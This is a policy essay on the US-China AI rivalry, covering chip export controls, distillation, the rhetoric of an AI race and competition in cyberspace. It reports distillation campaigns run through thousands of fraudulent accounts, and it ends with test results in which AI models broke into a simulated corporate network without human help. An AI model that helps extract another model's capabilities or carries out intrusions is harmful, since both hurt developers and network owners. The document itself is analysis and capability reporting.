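In leading-sector theory, a pioneer must keep its monopoly long enough to grow rich from it. In AI the monopoly often lasts only months. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months, although OpenAI had kept its methods secret, and Arbel and Tokson describe several other ways knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to take the lead. Chinese and American companies have also copied each other. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods.

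Competitors can also copy a model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This requires only an account, not the original model's weights. Anthropic reported what it called industrial-scale campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which it said had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed for those of busy customers. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the House committees say that federal investigators also found such accounts. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Rapid Embrace of AI in China* reports that China calls the allegations groundless.

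Distillation helps a follower stay close more than it helps a follower overtake, because it requires a better model to copy. It also means that American progress contributes to Chinese progress. If the chairmen are right that much of China's apparent advance depends on extraction, faster American progress would also speed up China's, and policing accounts might protect the lead better than spending another billion dollars on research.

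Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Both depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. AI research, by contrast, spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. This suggests that leading-sector theory may fit the chip industry better than it fits AI models.

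### Would self-improving AI bring back the first mover's advantage?

The best argument that a lead in AI could last is that rivals caught up in the past because human researchers improved AI at a human pace. An AI that could improve itself might advance too fast for anyone to copy.

The importance of a lead depends on the speed of progress as well as the lead's length in months. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path half a year behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If self-improvement makes capability double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If the rival needs those six months to reach the stage of self-improvement, the leader has that long to use its advantage, and the rival's eventual growth may come too late to matter.

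Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would speed up this much, because developers have so far had to multiply computing power to get steady gains. If chips and electricity held the leader back, rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. China would have an advantage in electricity, since it generated more than twice as much as the United States in 2023, according to CSIS.

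Self-improvement would challenge Ding's theory as well. People had to rewire factories for electricity, but AI agents can help with their own adoption by writing software, redesigning workflows and training staff. If agents took over most of this work, the decades of slow adoption Ding describes might shrink to a few years, and the country with the best agents would also spread AI fastest. This has clearly not happened yet. The United States has most of the best models, but about three-quarters of its businesses do not report using AI.

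If computing power becomes the bottleneck, though, whoever controls the supply of chips could slow a rival at the most important moment. The second set of economic theories addresses this kind of control.

### Hubs that can watch and cut off

Liberal scholars such as Keohane have long argued that trade makes countries depend on each other, so a country that hurts a trading partner also hurts itself. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that this dependence is unbalanced. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to join the best-connected points, where the customers, suppliers and expertise are. Companies build these hubs for profit, and governments later discover that they can use them to coerce other countries.

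A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian system that banks use to exchange payment messages, allowed both. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for. Britain had similar advantages before 1914, when much of the world's trade relied on London for finance and insurance.

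Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. A government also needs the legal power and the agencies to use that position. American spies could read a great deal of foreign internet traffic because so much of it crossed American companies' systems, which Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, called "a home game for us." But the US government had no comparable institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. A market with many sellers, such as the oil market, has no hub for a government to control.

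Closed and open AI models differ more under this theory than they do on benchmarks. People use a closed model through its developer's computers, so the developer can see their requests and close their accounts. This allowed Anthropic to count the exchanges and Washington to bar foreigners from one of the company's models in June. When customers run an open-weight model on their own servers, its developer can neither see their requests nor cut off their access. Chinese open models therefore weaken an American chokepoint without giving Beijing an equally strong one.

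### The chip supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips has more chokepoints than that of almost any other product. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, notes that components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and that some are so specialized that only a few companies make them.

| Step | Main suppliers |
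|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies |
| Design software | Mostly American companies, such as Synopsys and Cadence |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands, using American and German parts |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |
| Rare earths and several other minerals | Mostly Chinese processors |

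Nvidia designs a chip with American software and sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC prints it on silicon with ASML's machines and packages it with stacks of fast memory, mostly from South Korea. Other companies assemble the chips into servers and install them in data centers.

The United States manufactures few of these chips, but American tools and software are used at nearly every step of production. On this basis, Washington claims authority to bar foreign factories that use American technology from supplying certain Chinese customers. It also needs cooperation from allies, above all the Netherlands, whose government decides whether ASML may export.

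### Taiwan

Taiwan is an unusual hub because China claims it as its own territory and the United States might fight to defend it. If a war or blockade closed TSMC's factories, American companies and nearly everyone else would lose their main source of AI chips. China could not simply capture the factories and run them, because they depend on machines, spare parts, chemicals and software from countries that would probably stop supplying them.

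Some people think China's dependence on Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan, since China would damage its own economy by attacking. American chip controls may weaken that protection. If China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less when the factories are destroyed, and it might even gain relative to the United States, which would lose more. The effect is probably modest, because China still relies on Taiwan for many ordinary chips and a war would harm it in far more ways than the loss of semiconductors. Still, a policy meant to keep China behind in AI could slightly raise the risk of war in the place where war is already most likely. New TSMC factories in Arizona reduce American dependence on Taiwan's chips, but they also give Washington a little less reason to defend the island.

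### American controls up to November 2026

The United States first restricted exports to particular Chinese companies, including the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei, then extended the controls to whole classes of chips in 2022. The 2022 rules set performance limits, so Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within them. A year later, the United States tightened the limits to cover those chips too.

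The United States then partly reversed this policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, then a generation behind its best chips, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters of the sale argued that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents answered that China's greatest shortage was computing power. Beijing also had doubts. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were turning H200s away, but Beijing approved a first batch later that month.

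Chinese laboratories could also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad without importing anything. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule makes cloud access a chokepoint, and officials can enforce it only if they know who rents computing power from data centers in other countries.

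### Do the controls slow China down?

Restricting access to computing probably does slow Chinese AI developers, at least for now. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely. A company has an incentive to exaggerate the harm from a rule it wants Washington to drop, but Moonshot also has investors to reassure and would gain little by telling them to expect a slowdown.

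There is also good evidence that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Chinese companies have already taken a large share of a domestic AI chip market that Nvidia used to dominate. According to Manufacturing Business Technology, Huawei's chips partly support DeepSeek's V4 model, and the controls have improved coordination between Chinese designers, manufacturers and users. An expert it quotes thinks this "could fuel, not foil, China's ambitions." But Chinese chips gained customers partly because Washington had barred the best foreign ones, so their market share measures how much China has replaced foreign chips without showing that its own are as good.

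Controls also changed how Chinese developers work, because a shortage of chips gave them more reason to look for efficient methods. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American lead rested largely on computing power until o1 revealed a better method, after which Chinese laboratories could compete on ideas. The gap has narrowed further in some areas. The House committees cite an American developer's report that a September 2026 model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an Anthropic model from five months earlier. Nobody knows how far behind China would be if it had been able to buy chips freely. It might have caught up entirely, or it might have kept relying on Nvidia with little pressure to change.

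Controls can deny China computing power now and still strengthen its chip industry later. People who expect AI to transform national power within a few years should therefore favor using the chokepoint now, even if it never works again. If Ding is right that the gains will arrive over decades, the same controls may delay China only briefly while creating a permanent competitor to Nvidia.

### China's controls

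China has chokepoints too, and it has begun to use them. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which are used in chipmaking equipment, magnets and weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the controls for one year.

On October 16, 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public and foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

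The draft gives China some of the legal powers that Farrell and Newman think a state needs, but not a hub. American companies could keep using the Chinese models they already have, and when they needed newer ones, they could switch to American or European models at a higher price. Strict controls would also drive away the foreign users China has spent years attracting. The commerce ministry seems aware of this, since it said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

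### Why chokepoints wear out

Farrell and Newman predicted in 2019 that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will try to escape them. They pointed to the American ban on ZTE, after which Chinese leaders seemed to rethink their reliance on foreign chips.

Suppose losing access to Nvidia for a year would cost a Chinese company 100, and using a worse domestic chip costs it an extra 15 a year. The company should stay with Nvidia as long as it puts the yearly chance of a cutoff below 15 percent. Each new American restriction raises that estimate, and so does each reversal, because a later president can withdraw permission that an earlier one granted. Once enough companies switch, domestic suppliers gain money and experience. When their chips improve enough to cut the extra cost to 8, switching makes sense if the chance of a cutoff exceeds 8 percent. Even if Washington reopens the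 market, as it did with the H200, some former customers may no longer want to depend on American chips.

Some chokepoints last much longer than others. China has lacked ASML's best machines for years, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that had not yet made working chips. A replacement needs mirrors, light sources and thousands of other parts that work together, along with unwritten know-how. Farrell and Newman offer no timetable, so their prediction is useful as a warning but hard to disprove, because it is compatible with a chokepoint that lasts three years or one that lasts 20.

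They thought the greater danger to American power came from allies, who rely on these networks more heavily than China or Russia and could build credible alternatives. The Bennett School accuses Washington of already using its position to punish friends, citing a visa ban on the former European commissioner Thierry Breton. It advises middle powers to find their weak points and support open-source models. Vietnam, for example, combines a national technology company with foreign partners so that it doesn't depend wholly on either superpower. Few such countries could hurt the United States by leaving, but the Netherlands is an exception. If it let ASML sell its best machines to China, the American controls would lose their strongest part long before Chinese engineers finished developing their own machines.

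## Domestic politics, firms and the language of the race

The balance of power does not obviously explain why the United States loosened its chip controls in December 2025 and tightened them 11 months later. Some theories of rivalry therefore focus on the domestic companies, agencies and politicians who argue about what the rival is doing.

### The missile gap

The standard historical case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union could build a rocket powerful enough to carry a warhead to America. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25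 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States already had several times as many.

Air Force officers, whose service would get many of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Aerospace companies wanted contracts, and Democrats wanted an issue to use against President Eisenhower. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explained why such coalitions often win. Each member gains a lot if the public believes in the threat, while no single taxpayer loses enough to organize against the coalition. The members also tend to know more about the threat than anyone who might contradict them.

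They were not necessarily all lying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles to hide how few he had, and Eisenhower could not publish his best evidence without revealing how American spy planes had collected it. The error also had consequences. Kennedy's defense secretary told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority.

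### Who gains from a race with China

The closest parallel in AI dates from 2017. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry. Their evidence is the public record of advertisements, testimony, lobbying and contracts, which shows what companies said about China and what they wanted at the time:

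- Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the notes he brought along: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."
- Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million.
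- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI."
- OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Legislators have absorbed some of this language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies recurring themes in the congressional "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, including "AI nationalism," the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. This kind of analysis can identify a shared assumption, but it cannot show who persuaded whom.

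Companies clearly use the race to get what they want, but this is weaker evidence about whether the race is real, because a company can profit from a true claim. Companies with opposite interests also claim that there is a race. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country." Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, answers that the United States should get AI systems based on American technology out into the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and AMD would like to sell to them, so each position suits the company that holds it, though either could also be sincere.

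Some of the people who shaped American policy had nothing to sell, so an explanation based only on money does not account for them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and other research groups whose staff influenced the Biden administration. (The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Journalists at Axios wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. This does not prove that the officials were sincere, since officials talk to journalists partly to persuade them, but it is what one would expect if they were.

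Nearly all this research is about Washington, where lobbying leaves public records. Chinese chipmakers presumably gain from fear of American controls in the same way, but outsiders know far less about how they lobby the government in Beijing.

### The race as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) follows the race argument through speeches, bills and company filings. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice." It holds that each month gained adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. In its filing, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose to China without it.

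Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. It would help only if a technological lead lasted, rules slowed developers a lot, and moving faster with fewer safeguards made the country more secure overall.

Abiri cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, as evidence against a lasting lead. But percentages understate the American lead, which has averaged about seven months, and a short lead can still last if the leader keeps improving its models.

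Abiri cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI developers with a lead of only seven months over China. A three-month safety review before each release would use up almost half of that lead for users of the model, although the developer could keep training the next one. A rule's effect on the lead therefore depends on whether it delays release or research, a distinction politicians overlook when they treat all regulation as helping China.

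Abiri's third objection is that deregulation leaves everyone exposed to the same dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, whichever country is ahead.

The race argument does not always decide policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, even though many senators say that the United States must beat China. California's governor did veto SB 1047, but he gave mainly other reasons.

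### How speech becomes policy

Talk of a race can have an effect even if nobody lies or profits. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed the theory of securitization. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. Otherwise the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people weigh benefits against drawbacks.

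Critics of the AI race combine this theory with an older idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumor that it is failing and withdraw their money. For AI, the steps would be these:

1. An American politician or company says that losing to China in AI would endanger the country's freedom or survival.
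2. Congress, officials and enough of the public accept this.
3. The government spends more, restricts exports and drops rules it would otherwise have kept.
4. Chinese leaders see these measures and prepare for a hostile United States.
5. American officials cite China's preparations as proof that the original claim was right.

There is good evidence that American policy followed the first three steps, at least in part. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The controls came in October 2022, but the spending request only slightly more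 than doubled by 2024, so the audience accepted only part of the argument.

In the survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. People in the two leading countries may see AI as a contest, or they may expect their own governments to write better rules.

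China's response is harder to attribute to American rhetoric, because the United States also took action. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted to American restrictions. The research firm Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect," in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Both accounts are about chip controls, which would have provoked a response however mildly Washington had announced them.

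In a few cases, the rhetoric itself has had an effect. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

A Chinese engineer describes feeling the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He reasons that if he stopped helping, other companies would build the same systems anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." He also writes that he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. An American executive could have given the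 same reasons for carrying on, though Liu is only one person and the arms race he describes is between companies more than countries.

### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate within days that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment." In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) studied how people interpreted the release by comparing US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and discussions on Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu from the following months.

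The most informative disagreement among the four groups was about the chips. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, a weaker design made for sale in China under American export controls. A House committee saw a gap in the controls and accused Nvidia of skirting them, while Xinhua took R1 as proof that the American "technology blockade" had failed. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated too, but they pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, which had just fallen enough in one day to cut the company's value by nearly $600 billion.

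Both governments found support in R1 for what they already wanted to do. American officials could argue for tighter controls and Chinese officials for more self-reliance. A poor model might have been just as useful to them, since Washington could have said the controls were working and Beijing that China needed its own chips sooner. American officials also concluded that the country had to build data centers faster, although R1 needed far less computing power than people had assumed, which might have suggested building fewer.

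Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as evidence of a race. Their comparison of how officials and users of Reddit and Zhihu described R1 shows that the same event can support very different stories, and that enthusiasts in both countries noticed things the official versions left out. It cannot show that the stories caused the spending. That would require finding a budget or a rule that would have been different if officials had described R1 differently. Reddit and Zhihu users are also not typical citizens, and Chinese censors limit what people can post on Zhihu.

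### A race without a finish line

The AI Action Plan compares the competition to the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing that would end the race. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's capacity for AI research and monitoring it forever, or by threatening annihilation. They argue that if officials mean this by "winning," they should tell voters. Otherwise, in their view, an American lead in AI is worth having, like a lead in any other industry, but governments should still weigh the downsides of pursuing it, as they do with medicines and cars.

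Officials have disagreed about what winning the race means. Under Biden, many thought it meant reaching AGI first, so they tried to cut off China's access to chips. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack," which is a reason to sell chips. These nearly opposite policies toward the same rival are some of the best evidence that ideas matter. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* attributes the lack of clear goals to disagreement inside both governments.

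There can still be a race without a finish line. Britain and Germany had none before 1914, and historians still call their naval build-up an arms race. People who expect self-improving AI to give one country a decisive advantage believe there is a finish line of sorts. Arbel and Tokson call deploying superintelligence before anyone can align it "collective suicide with extra steps." Their argument is strongest against officials who expect neither AGI nor war and still say that no cost is too high.

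*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the University of Cambridge, presents a similar view. Verity Harding, who used to run policy at DeepMind, accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI but thinks that calling it an arms race makes the competition worse. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says that leaders who don't know where the finish line is will follow the single rule of "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up." The historian Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressure has driven past competitions as much as real strategic need has. The economist Diane Coyle thinks the metaphor harms middle powers by making AI policy look like a choice between sides. The project brought the contributors together to challenge the idea of a race, so their agreement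 is not independent evidence against it.

### Racing for prestige

States also compete for status, meaning a high rank that other states recognize. Only one country can be first, so status is scarce even when safety and wealth are not. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart has studied the space race as a competition for status.

When President Kennedy decided to go to the Moon, he was looking for a contest that suited the United States, not for a military advantage. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his vice president which space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win." In 1962 he privately told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space." NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4 percent.

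A state that wants security has reason to hide its best capabilities, but one that wants status has to show them off. There are signs of both in AI. The White House's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance goes beyond what security requires, and Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. The NSA, by contrast, did not advertise its use of Anthropic's Mythos. But publicity is poor evidence of wanting status, because AI companies also need it to attract customers and investors.

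Stronger evidence for the status explanation would be a government spending heavily on an AI feat with little practical use, as the United States did with Apollo. Neither government has clearly done this. Status seems to explain the tone of the competition and the headlines about small changes in model rankings better than it explains how money is spent.

Status can make a rivalry easier or harder to settle. Each country can take pride in a different achievement, and China already presents itself as the power that spreads AI widely and shares it with poorer countries. But a government that has promised its voters victory may find an equal agreement humiliating. Harding considers the space race a hopeful example, because diplomacy turned it into cooperation under common rules. By then the Americans had also won, and the public could see it. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI offers no such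 visible win, neither government will have an obvious occasion to declare victory and relax.

### What if the talk stopped?

Speeches can start a race if the two countries are in a stag hunt, because they can destroy the trust that keeps both sides from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they change nothing. In the earlier example of a stag hunt, each side would hold back only if it put the chance of the other's restraint above 44 percent. If both governments started at 50 percent, a year of speeches about dominance that lowered the figure to 40 would start a race. Stopping the speeches would not be enough to end it, because each government would then have seen the other racing.

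Realists reply that the capabilities and the hostility came before the talk of a race, and that politicians use the word because they see a race already under way. The dispute over Taiwan already existed when China set out in 2014 to lead the semiconductor industry. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called China's "Sputnik moment." Two months later the State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American alarm about an AI race followed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China has spent a decade speeding the flow of dual-use technology, including AI, to its military.

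The dates support the realists against the broad claim that American rhetoric invented the competition. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it invented a race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." China's AI+ plan does not mention AGI. The country's March 2026 five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" toward it, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would require. A secret project could exist, but those who believe in one have not yet produced evidence.

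If American officials stopped talking about a race, much of the competition would continue. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, which would still want to beat each other. China would keep its new chip factories. Chatham House reports that commercial AI companies are increasingly embedded in national defense, and they would still have contracts to protect. Domestic policy would probably change first. American companies would have to argue against each safety rule on its merits, and people in China who want guardrails would have an easier time.

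Events in late 2026 have been a small and imperfect test of these theories. Trump received Xi in Washington in September, and the two planned to continue discussing AI in Shenzhen in November. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect that same month.

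## Does rivalry theory explain competition in cyberspace?

The United States and China are not at war, but each accuses the other of breaking into its networks. A cyber operation uses access to someone else's computers to copy information, change it or stop machines from working. AI is already good at carrying out these operations, so cyberspace seems a natural place to look for an AI arms race, though hacking differs from armed force in ways that older theories of rivalry did not have to consider.

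### How hacking differs from armed force

A cyber tool can lose most of its value the first time a state uses it. Attackers need a way into one particular system, and they may spend months gaining access and learning how the system is set up. That way in usually works only while the system's owner is unaware of it. Once defenders discover the flaw that let the attackers in, they and everyone else who runs the same software can repair it. A missile, by contrast, can hit any target in range even if the target's owner knows all about the missile.

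Victims also struggle to find out who attacked them. Hackers route their attacks through computers in other countries, and unrelated groups use the same tools. Investigators often identify the culprit, but this can take months, and publishing the evidence may reveal how they got it.

Most state hacking is spying, and destructive attacks have been rare and fairly easy to recover from. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, whereas a bombed power station can take months to rebuild.

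### Breaking in for defense

Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applied the security dilemma to hacking. A review in Lawfare divides his argument into three steps. First, a state that wants the option of a cyberattack later has to break into foreign networks in advance, because gaining access takes time. Second, even a state that wants only to protect itself has reason to break in, since it can watch foreign hackers from inside their networks and learn what they are planning. Third, a government that discovers an intruder cannot tell whether the purpose is attack or defense, so it fears that the intruder is preparing an attack.

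The security dilemma is more severe in cyberspace than it was for the navies Jervis wrote about. A fleet needs time to change from patrolling to attacking, but a spy already inside a power company's network may be able to sabotage it at short notice.

Recent accusations fit Buchanan's account. In August 2026, American authorities seized web domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used to target critical infrastructure. In *China rejects US cyber smear*, published by the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry denied the accusation and accused the NSA of planting the means to disrupt China's national time service. Each government describes the other's access as preparation for destruction. But a government would say this whether the intruder was preparing an attack or only watching for signs of one, so the accusations don't show how often intrusions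 are defensive.

AI models can now cause the same alarm before anyone has used them in an attack. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. According to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not claim that either had been used to attack China. His worry was reasonable because the NSA was using Mythos on foreign networks as well as American ones, but it was also reasonable for the US to want to use it for defense.

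### Constant small gains

In *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue that states hack mainly to steal, not to threaten. A state might steal an engine design one month and government employees' records the next. Neither theft would justify a war, but over the years such gains could shift the balance of power.

Fischerkeller (2023), in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, argues that a state's security depends on different things in nuclear, conventional and cyber competition. With nuclear weapons, it depends on what the adversary believes about retaliation. With conventional forces, it depends on matching strategy to the offense-defense balance. In cyberspace, in his view, it depends on keeping the initiative by continually achieving faits accomplis, which are gains a state makes before its rival can react. The rival must then accept the loss or escalate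 over something small.

Fischerkeller and Harknett challenge deterrence directly in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*. They complain that American strategy relied mainly on deterrence for most of a decade while the country lost ground. They argue that states are in "constant contact" because their networks are always connected, so a state that waits for an attack before acting will fall behind. They want American hackers to engage their opponents all the time.

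The theory predicts constant activity below the level of war and very little cyberwar. A reviewer in War on the Rocks judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had not so far contradicted the theory. The theory's claim that small thefts add up to a shift in power is much harder to test, because nobody can say how much of a country's growth came from stolen files.

### Speed, intensity and control

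Lennart Maschmeyer doubts that the gains are so large. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, he argues that improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the other two (Maschmeyer 2021). Hackers who move quickly have less time to learn how a system works, so they are likely to do less damage than they intended or to cause unintended damage. Larger effects are harder to confine and more likely to expose the hackers.

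His evidence comes from Russia's operations against Ukraine. The 2015 power cut was well controlled, but it took months to prepare and was soon over. In 2017, Russian hackers released NotPetya, malicious software that spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It was far more powerful, but it spread out of their control to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

Maschmeyer therefore thinks that defenders of persistent engagement exaggerate the threat. In *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (Maschmeyer, 2021), he compares hacking to older forms of subversion, which also looked promising but achieved little. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer leaves out several important factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022)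 that any operation relying on secret access faces the same trade-off, and that hacking becomes less effective as the goal becomes more urgent and important. If he is right, a government would find it hardest to sabotage a rival's AI project by hacking when it most wanted to.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity dilemma | States treat intrusions they discover as threats, even when the intruder wanted only warning | Governments that regularly find foreign hackers in critical systems and stay calm |
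| Persistence theory | Hacking below the level of war continues whatever states threaten | A major power that cuts back its hacking for years because of a threat |
| Subversive trilemma | Operations are rarely fast, powerful and well controlled at once | Repeated operations that are all three |

The theories can all be partly right. A state could gain little from hacking, keep doing it anyway, and frighten its rival in the process.

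### What AI hackers can do

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, called Zero Energy. Earlier test networks had a deliberately planted weakness for models to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

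| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

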